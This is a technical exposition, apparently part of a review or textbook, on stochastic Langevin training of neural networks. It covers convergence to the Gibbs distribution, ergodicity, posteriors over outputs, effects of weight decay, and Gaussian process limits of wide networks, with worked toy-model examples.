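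Without injected noise, minibatch training may converge to a single point instead of a distribution over weights. If the two-example model has neither weight decay nor injected noise, each step multiplies the distance w − 1 by 1 − 4η or by 1 − 16η, so for small η the weight converges to 1. Oberweis and Cayci (2025), in *Convergence of Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics in the Lazy Training Regime*, prove something similar for neural networks whose weights stay close to their starting values. They model minibatch noise as a random force that vanishes at a minimum of the loss, and show that the expected loss then approaches its minimum exponentially fast. Their title uses the name of Welling and Teh's method, but their equation has no separate injected noise, and its long-run state is a minimum of the loss, not a posterior. How closely ordinary minibatch training resembles posterior sampling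 is an empirical question, which comes up again with the accuracy of posterior predictions.

### Ergodicity and burn-in

Even with tiny steps and full-batch gradients, the weights need time to reach the Gibbs distribution. Researchers usually discard the early part of a run as burn-in because it still depends on the starting point. After that, an average over time in a single run can replace an average over many runs if training is ergodic, meaning that a long run spends time in each region of weight space in proportion to the region's probability under the Gibbs distribution.

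The two-weight model with y = 1 shows how this can fail. Its energy U has two minima of 0.75, at u = v = 0.71 and u = v = −0.71. The lowest path between them passes through the origin, where U = 1, so the barrier is 0.25 high. At T = 0.4, the noise carries the weights across easily. At T = 0.02, the barrier slows crossings by a factor of about e^(0.25/0.02) = e^12.5, or 270,000. Kramers' formula, the standard physics estimate for escape over a barrier, gives an average wait of 1.5 million units of training time, which is 150 million steps at η = 0.01. Fluctuations around either minimum die out in about 50 steps.

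After a million steps, a run that started in the positive valley will almost certainly still be there. The time average of u is then about 0.7, while its average over the Gibbs distribution is 0. But the output at x = 1 is uv, which is the same at (u, v) and (−u, −v). Because the two valleys are mirror images, the average output over one equals the average over both, so the output has reached equilibrium even though the weights haven't.

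Larger networks have many more such copies. Swapping two hidden neurons, together with their incoming and outgoing weights, doesn't change the function, so a network with 16 hidden neurons has up to 16! ≈ 2 × 10¹³ equivalent versions of any solution. No run could visit them all, but predicting the outputs doesn't require it.

A weaker property than ergodicity is therefore enough to estimate the posterior mean. Naveh and colleagues call training ergodic in the mean if the time-averaged output of one run converges to the ensemble average and its variance around that average goes to zero. The weights may take far longer to settle, or may never settle.

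Getting trapped in one valley of the loss matters if the valleys contain different functions. *Phase Transitions in Attention* describes a case with linear attention, where enough training data create two solutions with different losses. Some runs with Adam, a standard optimiser, ended in the worse solution, so the researchers trained several models for each dataset size and reported those that reached the better one. Langevin training would weight the two solutions correctly only if it ran long enough to cross between them many times.

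### Checks on trained networks

*What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (2021) compares several long runs of a sampler with momentum on the same network. It uses R̂, a statistic that compares the variation between runs with the variation within each run and is close to 1 if the runs agree. On image classification and film reviews, the runs mixed better in their predictions than in their weights. Most weights showed no sign of poor mixing, but some had very large values of R̂, so in those directions the runs were sampling different distributions. This fits the two-weight model, although a few runs could agree on predictions even if they all missed the same region.

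Naveh and colleagues measured correlation times in their set-up and found them considerably shorter for the outputs than for the weights. A short correlation time doesn't prove ergodicity, because a run trapped in one valley of the loss also has a short one. They treat the measured time as a lower bound on the true correlation time.

Part of the gap between weights and outputs probably comes from the number of weights. A network with 16 inputs and 200 hidden neurons has 3,400 weights, and 110 examples can constrain only a small part of them. In directions the data don't constrain, only weight decay pulls the weights back. With the first layer's decay of 0.05, this takes about 20 units of training time, or 20,000 steps at η = 0.001. The training loss in these experiments levelled off after about 10,000 steps, so the weights can still be drifting after the loss curve flattens.

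They also argue that a large excess of weights makes ergodicity more likely. In problems with many more variables than constraints, good solutions tend to form connected regions, so a run can move between them without climbing a barrier.

Their main numerical check uses the outputs of 500 networks of width 200, trained at η = 0.003 with different random seeds. They cut the time series into windows, averaged the output at a test point over each window and all the seeds, and measured how much these averages varied from window to window. If averaging over time works, this variance should be

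σ_m²·τ/(n_epochs·n_seeds),

where σ_m² is the variance of the output itself and τ its correlation time. On a logarithmic plot against the window length, that is a line with a slope of −1, and the fitted slope was approximately −1.

The test is good at finding slow drift, which would flatten the line, but less good at finding permanent trapping. A run that never leaves a valley shifts the average in every window by the same amount, so it adds nothing to the variance between windows. Detecting trapping requires comparing averages over different groups of seeds. Naveh and colleagues consider the accuracy of their predicted outputs the most robust evidence of ergodicity in the mean.

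### Convergence theorems

Theorems about the speed of convergence usually start from the free energy, which falls until the distribution p of the weights is the Gibbs distribution p_∞. Write D for the integral of p·ln(p/p_∞), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero only if the two distributions are equal. The free energy exceeds its minimum by exactly T·D, and its rate of decline gives

dD/ds = −T ∫ p‖∇ln(p/p_∞)‖² dw.

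If p_∞ satisfies a log-Sobolev inequality, the integral is at least 2ρD for every distribution p, where the constant ρ > 0 depends only on p_∞. D then shrinks at least as fast as exp(−2ρTs). In the one-weight model ρ = 3/T, so the rate 2ρT is 6 at every temperature.

Barriers make the rate tiny. In the two-weight model with y = 1 and T = 0.02, it can't exceed about 3 × 10⁻⁶, because the distribution can't settle faster than runs cross between valleys. If the barrier height stays fixed as T falls, the constant typically worsens exponentially. No theorem can avoid this in general, because sampling from a neural network's posterior is NP-hard in the worst case.

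*Langevin Monte-Carlo Provably Learns Depth Two Neural Nets at Any Size* (Kumar, Jha and Mukherjee, 2025) proves convergence to the Gibbs distribution itself. The result applies to training with discrete steps and covers networks with one hidden layer of any width, on any training data, for regression and classification. The weight decay must exceed a threshold that doesn't grow with the network. The speed of convergence depends on the Poincaré constant, which is related to the log-Sobolev constant and controls how quickly variances decay. The weight decay ensures that this constant is positive, but barriers can make it extremely small, so the theorem doesn't guarantee convergence within a practical time.

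Tsipory and colleagues avoid the log-Sobolev constant. Their networks can have several hidden layers and start training from random weights drawn from the prior. They use a version of the second law of thermodynamics to bound how far the distribution of the weights can ever move from the prior, and the bound is tighter at higher temperatures. Events that are rare enough at the start therefore stay rare throughout training.

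One such event is a breakdown of the neural tangent kernel (NTK), which for two inputs is the inner product of the gradients of the network's outputs with respect to all the weights. If the NTK matrix on the training inputs has no eigenvalue near zero, gradient descent can reduce every training error.

For n examples, their theorem needs a temperature T of at most order λ/n and a width of at least order n/(λT), up to logarithms, where λ measures how distinguishable the training inputs are. The expected training loss then satisfies

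⟨L(s)⟩ ≤ (⟨L(0)⟩ − L_∞)·exp(−cλNs/n) + L_∞,

where c is a constant, N the width and L_∞ a floor that noise keeps the loss from falling below. This is the form for the standard parameterisation, in which the network has no extra scaling factors. The exponent doesn't contain T, so weaker noise doesn't slow the fall of the loss. For one hidden layer the floor is about nT once the network is wide enough, which in this convention is the output noise variance. Their experiments at temperatures of 1/(10n), 1/(50n) and 1/(100n) found plateaus in the training loss proportional to T.

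The theorem's bound on the loss is reassuring for predictions of average outputs, but it doesn't show that the distribution of the weights is close to the Gibbs distribution. In the two-weight model at T = 0.02, runs that all start in the positive valley reach their equilibrium loss within a few units of training time. The distribution of their weights remains wrong for more than a million units, because half of the runs should be in the other valley.

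The conditions are also far from those of typical experiments. To push the floor below a fixed small value with n training examples, a network with one hidden layer needs a width of order n², and a deeper one needs n³. For 110 examples, that is about 12,000 and 1.3 million neurons, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. The activation must be smooth and bounded, at least in the last hidden layer, which rules out both the ReLU and the quadratic networks of Naveh and colleagues. The proof is for continuous-time training, which has no discretisation error.

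The temperature condition is harder to relax than the width condition. At much higher temperatures, known bounds imply that the training loss and the loss on new data are nearly equal. A network can't predict random labels on new data, so at those temperatures it can't fit random training labels either.

A run can avoid some of the wait for crossings between valleys by starting at a high temperature and cooling. In the two-weight model, lowering the temperature from 0.4 to 0.02 during training leaves half of the runs in each valley, as the Gibbs distribution requires, even though crossings at 0.02 are extremely rare. *Learning Rate Decay Can Exponentially Accelerate SGD for Global Optimization of Nonconvex Functions* (Ozgul, Herman and colleagues, 2026) proves a version of this idea for a training rule whose temperature is half the step size η. For functions that split, after a rotation,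 into a sum of functions of a few variables each, a fixed small step size can take time exponential in the number of variables to find the best minimum, while a decreasing step size takes only polynomial time because each hotter phase provides a good starting distribution for the next. The loss of a neural network doesn't generally split this way, so for networks the theorem supports slow cooling only as a heuristic.

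### Long training and weak noise

Equilibrium theory takes training time to infinity at a fixed temperature and may then lower the temperature. Noiseless training sets the temperature to zero first and then runs for a long time. Taking the limits in these different orders can give different answers.

In the two-weight model, a run that starts at u = v = 0 without noise stays there, with an output of 0. With noise at any temperature T > 0, it leaves after a time that grows only logarithmically in 1/T, and at low temperature its output is then close to 0.5. A run that starts at u = v = 0.1 always ends in the positive valley if there is no noise, but at any positive temperature it eventually spends equal time in both valleys.

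The difference is larger if the weight decay shrinks along with the temperature so that the prior variance stays fixed. Suppose a second weight multiplies an input feature that is zero in every training example. The loss doesn't depend on this weight, so only decay and noise act on it. With a prior variance of 0.4, the decay is T/0.4, and the weight loses its dependence on its initial value over a time of about 0.4/T. At T = 0, the weight keeps its initial value. At any positive temperature, it eventually has mean 0 and variance 0.4. The two cases therefore give different predictions for a new input where the feature is nonzero.

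In very wide networks, the same effect distinguishes two theories. *Learning Curves for Deep Neural Networks* explains that noiseless training gives the prediction of a Gaussian process with the NTK as its kernel, plus a term that depends on the initial weights. Langevin training to equilibrium gives a Gaussian process with the NNGP kernel, which is the covariance of the outputs under the prior, and no term that depends on the initial weights. Helias and colleagues make the same distinction between the two kinds of training.

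*Applications of Statistical Field Theory in Deep Learning* (2025) derives an equation for the average output of a wide network during noisy training that covers both the NTK and equilibrium results. The equation combines a term for noiseless NTK training with integrals over earlier times. These integrals are multiplied by the noise strength, and the influence of earlier times fades over a period inversely proportional to that strength. As the noise goes to zero at a fixed training time, the integrals vanish and only the NTK result remains. If the noise strength is fixed instead, the integrals build up fully once training has lasted longer than the fading period, and the network approaches the equilibrium result. A network trained with weak noise can therefore behave like an NTK network for a long time.

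Cooling schedules also change the distribution of the final weights. Tsipory and colleagues prove that a network with one hidden layer can reach zero training loss if training starts with noise and weight decay and later switches to plain gradient descent. The final weights then depend on where the noisy phase ended, so they are no longer a sample from the Gibbs distribution at the earlier temperature.

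### Starting from a known answer

Runs from different starting points can agree while all are trapped far from equilibrium, so comparing them, which is the usual test for equilibrium, can mislead. *Gibbs Sampling the Posterior of Neural Networks* (Piccioli, Troiani and Zdeborová, 2023) notes this problem and proposes a test in which one run starts at equilibrium by construction.

The test needs artificial labels. For the training rule in this reference, the recipe would be as follows:

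1. Draw the weights of a "teacher" network from the prior, with variance T/γ.
2. Compute the teacher's outputs on the training inputs and add Gaussian noise of variance T/2 to get the labels.
3. Start one run at the teacher's weights and another at the starting point to be tested.
4. Follow some quantity, such as the error on test inputs, in both runs, and note when the second run begins to fluctuate around the average of the first.

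The teacher's weights are an exact sample from the posterior, because drawing weights and then labels gives the same joint distribution as drawing labels and then weights from the posterior. The first run starts from the teacher's weights, so most quantities have their equilibrium values from the beginning. If their values in the second run still differ from those in the first, the second run hasn't reached equilibrium.

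The time at which the two meet is a lower bound, because other quantities may take longer to agree. For example, in the two-weight model with T = 0.02, a teacher in the positive valley and a run in the negative valley would agree on uv almost at once but disagree on u for millions of steps. In comparisons with other common tests, the teacher test gave a higher lower bound and so caught more failures. It can't certify a run on real data, where nobody knows a posterior sample in advance, but one can use it to find how long runs need to be on artificial data of the same size.

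### Averages over too few samples

After burn-in, a run must still be long enough to give a precise average. Successive steps are strongly correlated, so the average over a million steps may be only as precise as one over a few thousand independent samples. In the one-weight model, the time average of w over S units of training time has a variance of 0.089/S, so reaching a standard error of 0.01 takes 889 units, equivalent to about 1,300 independent samples.

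The number of steps this requires depends on η, which creates a trade-off with the discretisation error:

| Step size η | Excess variance of the weight | Steps for a standard error of 0.01 in the mean |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.15% | 889,000 |
| 0.01 | 1.5% | 89,000 |
| 0.1 | 18% | 8,900 |
| 0.3 | 82% | 3,000 |

Sommer and colleagues recommend reducing the step size until the discretisation error is smaller than the errors from minibatches and finite training time, but no further, because even smaller steps only slow the run down.

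Naveh and colleagues trained their networks with one hidden layer for 2 million steps, or 2,000 units of training time at η = 0.001. They trained their convolutional networks for about 500,000 steps and saved the outputs on every test image every 1,000 steps. For the convolutional networks, they defined burn-in as the time until the training loss came within 5% of its final value. They found that value by waiting until the loss had stayed constant, apart from fluctuations, for about 500,000 steps.

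Using too few samples also biases the comparison between theory and experiment. Suppose the theory predicts the posterior mean perfectly, and the measured average differs from it by a random error δ. The mean squared difference between the two is then the average of δ², which is always positive, so the theory looks worse than it is. This bias was the largest statistical error in all their experiments.

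They estimated the size of this bias by repeating the convolutional runs with three to seven seeds. A single output fluctuated around its time average with a standard deviation of about 0.1. The error in the mean squared difference was about 0.0002, as expected from 50 independent snapshots. The smallest difference they measured was about 0.007, so the bias was a small part of it. In a test with only ten training images, they used four seeds for networks of up to 80 channels and 10 to 16 seeds for wider ones. They subtracted the estimated bias from the results of this test.

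## From a distribution over weights to a posterior over outputs

Many different weight settings can compute the same function. In the two-weight model f(x) = uvx, any u and v whose product is 1 give f(x) = x, such as u = v = 1 or u = 4, v = ¼. The probability of a function is the total probability of all the weight settings that compute it. Since a prediction depends only on the function, the Gibbs distribution over weights therefore determines a distribution over outputs.

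### Adding up the weights behind each function

Physicists write the sum as

P(f) = ∫ p(w) δ[f − f_w] dw,

where p(w) is the Gibbs distribution, f_w is the function that the weights w compute, and the integral runs over all weights. The delta function δ(z) is a spike at z = 0 with an area of one, the limit of a Gaussian density whose width shrinks to zero. Inside the integral, it keeps the weights that compute f and drops the rest. One can estimate the same quantity by counting: draw many weight settings from p(w), find the share whose output lies in a narrow interval, and divide that share by the interval's length. Helias and colleagues define a probability density as the limit of this ratio for ever narrower intervals.

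The Gibbs density is the likelihood exp(−L/(2σ²)) times a Gaussian prior over the weights. The loss depends on the weights only through the outputs, so it has the same value for every weight setting that computes f. The likelihood is therefore constant inside the integral and comes out in front:

P(f) ∝ exp(−L(f)/(2σ²)) · P₀(f), with P₀(f) = ∫ P₀(w) δ[f − f_w] dw.

Here P₀(w) is the Gaussian prior with variance T/γ for each weight, and P₀(f) is the prior over outputs, the distribution of functions that the network computes when its weights are drawn from P₀(w).

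Naveh and colleagues point out that the likelihood doesn't depend on the network's architecture. Width, depth and activation function affect only P₀(f), so this prior contains all of the network's inductive bias, the tendency to favor some functions over others before training on any data. Two networks with the same prior over outputs therefore make the same average predictions. For example, when T = 0.4 and γ = 2, the two weights in f(x) = (w₁ + w₂)x each have a prior variance of 0.2. Their sum has variance 0.4, the same as the single weight in the one-weight model, so Langevin training gives both models the same distribution over functions.

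### Outputs at the training points and one test point

A function has values at infinitely many inputs, so δ[f − f_w] imposes infinitely many conditions. Naveh and colleagues define it by describing functions with a finite set of coordinates, putting an ordinary delta function on each, and taking the limit as the number of coordinates grows. The loss depends only on the outputs f₁, …, f_n at the n training inputs, so a prediction at one test input involves only these and the test output f_*. The delta function then becomes a product of n + 1 ordinary ones.

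The test output doesn't appear in the loss, so training data can affect it only because the prior links it to the training outputs. In the one-weight model with a test input of x = 2, the prior allows only pairs with f_* = 2f₁. Training moves the average of f₁ from 0 to 2/3, so the average of f_* moves from 0 to 4/3. If f₁ and f_* were independent under the prior, the training example would have no effect on f_*.

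It follows that one can skip the posterior over weights altogether. For labels without noise, Helias and colleagues write the posterior of the test output as a ratio,

p(f_* | y₁, …, y_n) = P₀(y₁, …, y_n, f_*) / P₀(y₁, …, y_n).

The numerator is the joint prior density of the labels and the test output. The denominator, the model evidence, is the prior density of the labels alone and measures how well the prior predicts the data. Output noise only adds a Gaussian term of variance σ² to the training outputs in both densities.

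### The partition function

One function contains both the mean and the covariance of the outputs. Naveh and Ringel use the partition function

Z(J) = ∫ P₀(f) exp(−L(f)/(2σ²) + J₁f₁ + … + J_n f_n + J_* f_*) df,

which has one extra variable, a source, for each output. The name comes from field theory, where sources correspond to particle currents. Here they are only a device for taking averages, and one sets them to zero at the end. Differentiating Z with respect to J_* puts a factor f_* into the integral, and dividing by Z normalises the result, so

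⟨f_*⟩ = ∂ ln Z/∂J_* at J = 0.

The second derivatives of ln Z are the covariances, ⟨f_μ f_ν⟩ − ⟨f_μ⟩⟨f_ν⟩.

In the one-weight model with the training input x = 1 and the test input x = 2, the integral is Gaussian and gives

ln Z = (2/3)(J₁ + 2J_*) + (1/15)(J₁ + 2J_*)² + constant.

The first derivative with respect to J_* is 4/3, which is the average output at x = 2. The second derivative, 8/15 (about 0.53), is the variance of that output. The mixed derivative, 4/15, is the covariance between the outputs at the two inputs.

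We can write down Z without a formula for P₀(f) by replacing each f in the exponent with the network's output f_w, which turns Z into an average over Gaussian weights. We can also attach sources to quantities other than outputs. *A unified theory of feature learning in RNNs and DNNs* (2026) does this to obtain the posterior statistics of any function of the weights. The integral for Z is hard to evaluate if P₀(f) isn't Gaussian.

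### The variance and the gain from an ensemble

At each test input, the theory predicts a mean output f̄, which corresponds to the average over time and seeds, and a variance Σ, which describes a single network that stops training at an arbitrary late moment. That network's output is f̄ + δ, where the deviation δ has mean zero and variance Σ. If the true value is y_*, the expected squared error is

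⟨(f̄ + δ − y_*)²⟩ = (f̄ − y_*)² + 2(f̄ − y_*)⟨δ⟩ + ⟨δ²⟩ = (f̄ − y_*)² + Σ.

The middle term vanishes because ⟨δ⟩ = 0. Helias and colleagues derive this for Gaussian outputs, but the argument uses only the mean and variance, so it holds for any posterior. Averaging the expression over a test set gives the expected test error of one trained network.

The average output of M independent networks has the same mean as the output of one network, and its variance is Σ/M. Averaging infinitely many networks therefore reduces the expected squared error of one network by Σ. Suppose the true function in the one-weight model is f(x) = x, so the true value at x = 2 is 2. A single network has an expected squared error of 0.98, of which 0.53 is variance. Averaging ten networks lowers the error to 0.50, and averaging infinitely many lowers it to 0.44. A larger ensemble can't remove the remaining error, because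 weight decay keeps the mean output at 4/3.

### The two-weight model's prior

All of these quantities are also computable for the two-weight model, although its outputs aren't Gaussian. Let w now stand for the product uv, the output at x = 1. Under the prior, u and v are independent Gaussians with variance 0.4. If u is fixed, w is Gaussian with variance 0.4u², and averaging over u gives

P₀(w) = (2.5/π)·K₀(2.5|w|).

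K₀ is a modified Bessel function, which grows like −ln|w| near zero and falls roughly exponentially far from it. The factor 2.5 is γ/T.

The prior is a mixture of Gaussians, narrow for small u and wide for large u. It puts more probability both near zero and far from it than a single Gaussian with the same variance, 0.16. About 40% of the prior lies within 0.1 of zero, compared with 20% for the Gaussian, and about 2% lies more than three standard deviations from zero, compared with 0.3%.

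Similar formulas exist for deeper networks. *Minimaxity and Admissibility of Bayesian Neural Networks* (2026) explains that the density of a product of any number of independent, zero-mean Gaussians is a Meijer-G function, of which K₀ is a special case. *Precise characterization of the prior predictive distribution of deep ReLU networks* (2021) uses these functions to analyze finite networks because integrating a product of two of them gives another Meijer-G function, which keeps repeated integrals manageable.

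The prior of a deep ReLU network also has a point mass at zero, meaning a positive probability that the output is exactly zero. If the neurons have no biases (constants added to their inputs), each one outputs zero for a given input with probability ½, so a whole layer of N neurons outputs zero with probability 2^(−N). With three hidden layers of three neurons, 33% of random networks (1 − (7/8)³) output zero for that input.

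### The two-weight model's posterior

For a fixed u, the two-weight model is ordinary linear regression with one unknown weight, v. The output at x = 1 has prior variance 0.4u² and the output noise is 0.2, so the average output is

y·0.4u²/(0.4u² + 0.2) = y·u²/(u² + ½).

The remaining step is to average this over u, weighting each value by its prior density times its evidence. The evidence is the density of the label y under a Gaussian with mean zero and variance 0.4u² + 0.2. The integral has to be done numerically, but it is only one-dimensional.

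The average output is 0.11y at |u| = 0.25 and 0.67y at |u| = 1. The evidence is the probability density of the label given u. For y = 1, it is 2.5 times as large at |u| = 1 as at |u| = 0.25, and for y = 2 it is about 160 times as large. A larger label therefore shifts the posterior over the hidden weight u, and with it the kernel, towards values that let the output follow the label more closely.

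| Output at x = 1 | y = 1 | y = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent with weight decay, no noise | 0.50 | 1.50 |
| Posterior mean | 0.41 | 1.42 |
| Posterior variance | 0.146 | 0.214 |

Doubling the label multiplies the posterior mean by about 3.5. The variance also depends on the label, whereas in the one-weight model it is 0.133 for every label.

The posterior mean also differs from the output that noise-free training reaches, even though both come from the same energy U. For y = 1, the output is 0.5 at both peaks of the density over the weights, but the density over outputs, proportional to exp(−(1 − w)²/0.4)·K₀(2.5|w|), is highest at w = 0 and falls steadily on both sides. For y = 2, the density over outputs has a peak at 1.43 and a very narrow spike at zero that contains almost no probability.

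The location of a peak depends on whether one measures probability per unit of weight space or per unit of output. The average output is the same either way, so it is a better quantity to predict than the most probable output.

The neural tangent kernel explains why probability accumulates near w = 0. In the two-weight model, the NTK at x = 1 is u² + v², the squared length of the gradient of the output. It is small near the origin, so a large region of weight space corresponds to a narrow range of outputs. *Renormalized Entropy from Symmetries* (Portilheiro, Liebana et al., 2026) gives the general rule. To obtain the density of a function, one divides the prior factor by the square root of the NTK's determinant, integrates the result over all the weights that compute the function, and multiplies by the likelihood. Functions that change slowly when the weights move therefore gain probability.

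### Weight decay as a penalty on outputs

The penalty that weight decay implies for outputs depends on the architecture. In the two-weight model, all weight pairs with uv = w give the output w. Among these pairs, the decay term (u² + v²)/2 is smallest when |u| = |v|, where it equals |w|. Noise-free training therefore minimises (y − w)² + |w|. For labels above ½, the solution is again the resting output y − ½, and for labels between −½ and ½ it is 0.

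The one-weight model has the penalty w²/2, which shrinks every output by the same factor and never sets one to zero. If the output w is a product of D weights, the penalty is (D/2)|w|^(2/D), a known result that Portilheiro and colleagues recover in the low-temperature limit. At D = 4 it is 2√|w|, which rises much more steeply near zero than |w|.

With noise, the weights also visit the more expensive points on the curve uv = w. The function K₀ adds up the contributions of all of them, and the effective penalty is −T·ln K₀(γ|w|/T). At T = 0.4 and w = 0.5, its slope is 1.35, compared with 1 for the penalty |w|. The noise thus strengthens the pull towards zero, which is another way to see why the posterior mean for y = 1 is below 0.5. In simulated training with γ = 0.2 and T = 0.25, Portilheiro and colleagues found the distribution of uv that the Bessel function predicts. (They write λ for γ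 and halve the squared loss.)

### Training without weight decay

Without weight decay, the two-weight model has no stationary distribution over weights, because the noise keeps spreading them along the endless valley uv = y. The distribution of outputs can still converge, because movement along the valley doesn't change uv and the loss gradient pushes the weights back when they move off it.

The limit of weak decay shows where the outputs should settle. For small γ,

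K₀(γ|w|/T) ≈ ln(2T/γ) − 0.58 − ln|w|.

The first term grows without limit as γ goes to zero, while the dependence on w stays the same size and so matters less. The distribution of outputs approaches exp(−L/T), as if every value of w had been equally likely beforehand. With T = 0.4, this is a Gaussian with variance 0.2 and mean equal to the label y.

This calculation takes training to equilibrium at each γ, then takes γ to zero, but training without weight decay has γ = 0 from the start. The order of these limits could matter, as it does for weak noise and long training. Portilheiro and colleagues prove that it doesn't matter in diagonal networks, which are linear networks where each input's coefficient is a separate product of two or more weights, as in the two-weight model. The proof requires a positive temperature and a convex loss that grows without bound as the coefficients grow.

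According to the theorem, the distribution of the weights after a training time s without weight decay approaches the Gibbs distribution with an effective decay of

γ_eff ≈ 1/(2s).

A rough argument gives the same formula. If no force acts on a weight, noise raises its variance to about 2Ts after time s. Under a weight decay of γ, the prior variance is T/γ, which equals 2Ts when γ = 1/(2s). Training without weight decay therefore behaves like training with a weight decay that shrinks over time. After 1,000 units of training time, or a million steps at η = 0.001, the effective decay is 0.0005. For y = 1 and T = 0.4, the Gibbs distribution with that decay has an average output of 0.96, slightly below the limit of 1.

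The theorem's bound on the remaining error shrinks only like 1/√(ln s), where s is the training time, so halving the bound requires raising s to the fourth power. Simulations converged faster than this bound. Portilheiro and colleagues ran 512 copies of a diagonal network with two inputs at T = 0.2, up to a training time of 10,000. The distribution of the coefficients was close to the predicted limit by a time of 1,000 and changed little afterwards. At intermediate times, the formula with the effective decay was more accurate than the limit.

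### Low-rank functions in linear networks

In diagonal networks, all coefficients become equally likely under the prior as the decay goes to zero. Linear networks with full weight matrices behave differently. An example is f(x) = Wx, where W = UVᵀ and U and V are n × n matrices. W has n singular values, the factors by which it stretches space along its principal directions, and its rank is the number of nonzero singular values.

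If the temperature goes to zero first, weight decay penalises the sum of the singular values of W. If the decay goes to zero at a fixed temperature, an entropy term ln Ω(W) remains, so the density over functions is proportional to exp(−L/T)·Ω(W). The entropy measures the relative volume of weight space that computes each W, excluding a divergent factor that is the same for every W. It is large when the product of W's smaller singular values is close to zero, because W then shrinks volumes in many subspaces of about n/2 dimensions.

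For a 2 × 2 matrix W, Ω(W) is the average of 1/‖Wq‖ over all unit vectors q. It equals 1 for the identity matrix and about 3.8 for a matrix with singular values 1 and 0.01, which is nearly rank one. If both matrices had the same loss, the nearly rank-one matrix would have about 3.8 times the density.

To test the prediction, Portilheiro and colleagues trained 2,048 copies of a 4 × 4 linear network without weight decay, with the identity matrix as the target and a temperature of 0.2. At long times, the smallest singular values were shifted towards zero, as the entropy term predicts. A distribution based on the loss alone didn't match the results. The effective-decay formula also closely described the earlier stages of training. Portilheiro and colleagues conjecture that their theorem on diagonal networks extends to this case, but they haven't proved it.

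### Collapse to zero in ReLU networks

Deep ReLU networks can lose everything they have learned if they train with noise and no weight decay for long enough. Portilheiro and colleagues call this neural heat death. They prove that the equilibrium probability of the zero function goes to one as the decay goes to zero at a fixed temperature, under three conditions:

- Multiplying all the weights by a positive number c multiplies the output by a fixed power of c. ReLU networks without biases have this property.
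- The loss is bounded below and grows without limit if one scales up any function other than zero.
- The weights that compute the zero function fill a positive volume of weight space, so that random weights have a positive probability of computing it.

As the weight decay γ shrinks, the prior variance T/γ grows, so typical weights become larger. The share of random weight settings whose output is zero stays the same, but all other settings produce larger outputs, and their loss grows until they have almost no posterior probability. The networks with zero output then have nearly all the probability, even though they may fit the data much worse than other networks.

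ReLU networks without biases meet the third condition if they have at least two hidden layers. A ReLU layer outputs only zeros and positive numbers, so if all the weights of the next layer are negative, every neuron in that layer outputs zero. Leaky ReLU multiplies negative inputs by a small number instead of setting them to zero, so its neurons don't switch off in this way. Squared error on a finite training set depends only on the network's outputs at the training inputs, so the theorem gives zero output on those inputs but doesn't determine the output elsewhere.

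Portilheiro and colleagues observed the collapse in a network with one input, three hidden layers of three neurons each, and 24 weights, trained on two points at T = 0.2. In 512 runs without weight decay, the share of networks with zero output rose towards one, and the average loss also rose. For four weight decay values from 0.003 to 0.1, the share at the end of training agreed with the Gibbs distribution. The predicted share rises smoothly to one as the weight decay goes to zero.

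## Gaussian process regression for very wide networks

In a very wide network, the prior over outputs is almost exactly Gaussian, so the integral over all the weights has a closed form. The average output of trained networks can then be calculated using only linear algebra. The inputs to the calculation are the data, the output noise σ² and the network's kernel.

### Why the outputs become Gaussian

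Take the network with one hidden layer, f(x) = a₁φ(w₁·x) + … + a_Nφ(w_N·x). Under the prior, the neurons have independent weights, so the N terms of the sum are independent and have the same distribution. Each term has mean zero, and the last layer's weight decay grows with N, so that the variance of the sum stays fixed. By the central limit theorem, the sum approaches a Gaussian as N grows. The argument also works for several inputs at once, because each neuron adds one contribution to the output at every input. The limit is therefore a Gaussian process with mean zero, and its kernel is

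K(x, x′) = c_a·⟨φ(w·x)φ(w·x′)⟩.

Here c_a = N·T/γ is the total prior variance of the output weights, and the average is over the weights w of a single hidden neuron. Products of two different neurons average to zero because their output weights are independent.

Fixing the hidden weights shows how fast the prior approaches a Gaussian process as the network widens. The outputs are then exactly Gaussian, with a covariance that is an average over the N hidden neurons. Different hidden weights give different covariances, so the prior is a mixture of Gaussians, as in the two-weight model. Widening that model to f(x) = (u₁v₁ + … + u_Nv_N)x, with the variance of each v reduced to 0.4/N, keeps the output variance at x = 1 at 0.16. The variances of the Gaussians in the mixture have a mean of 0.16 and a standard deviation of √(2/N) times that mean. This is 141% of the mean for N = 1, 14% for N = 100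 and 4.5% for N = 1,000, where the mixture is hard to tell from a single Gaussian.

### The kernel, layer by layer

In a deeper network, the same argument applies to each layer in turn. Let c_w be the prior variance of a weight times the number of inputs to its layer, and c_b the prior variance of the biases. As *Les Houches Lectures on Deep Learning at Large & Infinite Width* (2023) sets out, the kernel starts from the inputs, which have d components:

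K⁰(x, x′) = c_b + c_w·(x·x′)/d.

Each hidden layer then updates it:

K^l(x, x′) = c_b + c_w·⟨φ(u)φ(u′)⟩.

The numbers u and u′ are jointly Gaussian with mean zero, variances K^{l−1}(x, x) and K^{l−1}(x′, x′), and covariance K^{l−1}(x, x′). After L hidden layers, K^L is the NNGP kernel. For a layer with N inputs, the training rule gives c_w = N·T/γ.

The average has a closed form for some activation functions. For the ReLU it is

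⟨φ(u)φ(u′)⟩ = √(K(x, x)K(x′, x′))·[sin θ + (π − θ)cos θ]/(2π),

where θ is the angle whose cosine is the correlation of u and u′, and K is the kernel of the layer before. *Deep Neural Networks as Gaussian Processes* (2017) identifies the result as the arccosine kernel, which Cho and Saul had derived in 2009. For activations without a closed form, one computes the average numerically.

For example, suppose a ReLU network has no biases and c_w = 2, and two perpendicular inputs are scaled so that K⁰(x, x) = 1. The output variance stays at 1 at every depth, while the covariance of the two outputs grows from 0 to 0.32 after one hidden layer, 0.49 after two and 0.60 after three. Deeper ReLU networks are therefore more likely to give perpendicular inputs similar outputs.

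The early proofs for deep networks take the infinite-width limit in different ways. *Deep Neural Networks as Gaussian Processes* sends the layers to infinite width one after another, while *Gaussian Process Behaviour in Wide Deep Neural Networks* (2018) widens them all together, under assumptions about how fast each one grows.

### The formulas for the mean and variance

Let y be the list of n labels, K the n × n matrix of kernel values between training inputs, K\* the row of kernel values between a test input and the training inputs, and K\*\* the kernel value of the test input with itself. Each label is an output plus independent noise of variance σ² = T/2, so the labels have covariance K + σ²I, where I is the identity matrix. Their covariance with the test output f\* is K\*.

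Now subtract from f\* the combination K\*(K + σ²I)⁻¹y. The remainder has zero covariance with the labels, and for jointly Gaussian variables that makes it independent of them. Observing the labels therefore tells us nothing about the remainder, which keeps its prior mean of zero and its prior variance. The posterior of f\* is a Gaussian with

mean = K\*(K + σ²I)⁻¹y,

variance = K\*\* − K\*(K + σ²I)⁻¹K\*ᵀ.

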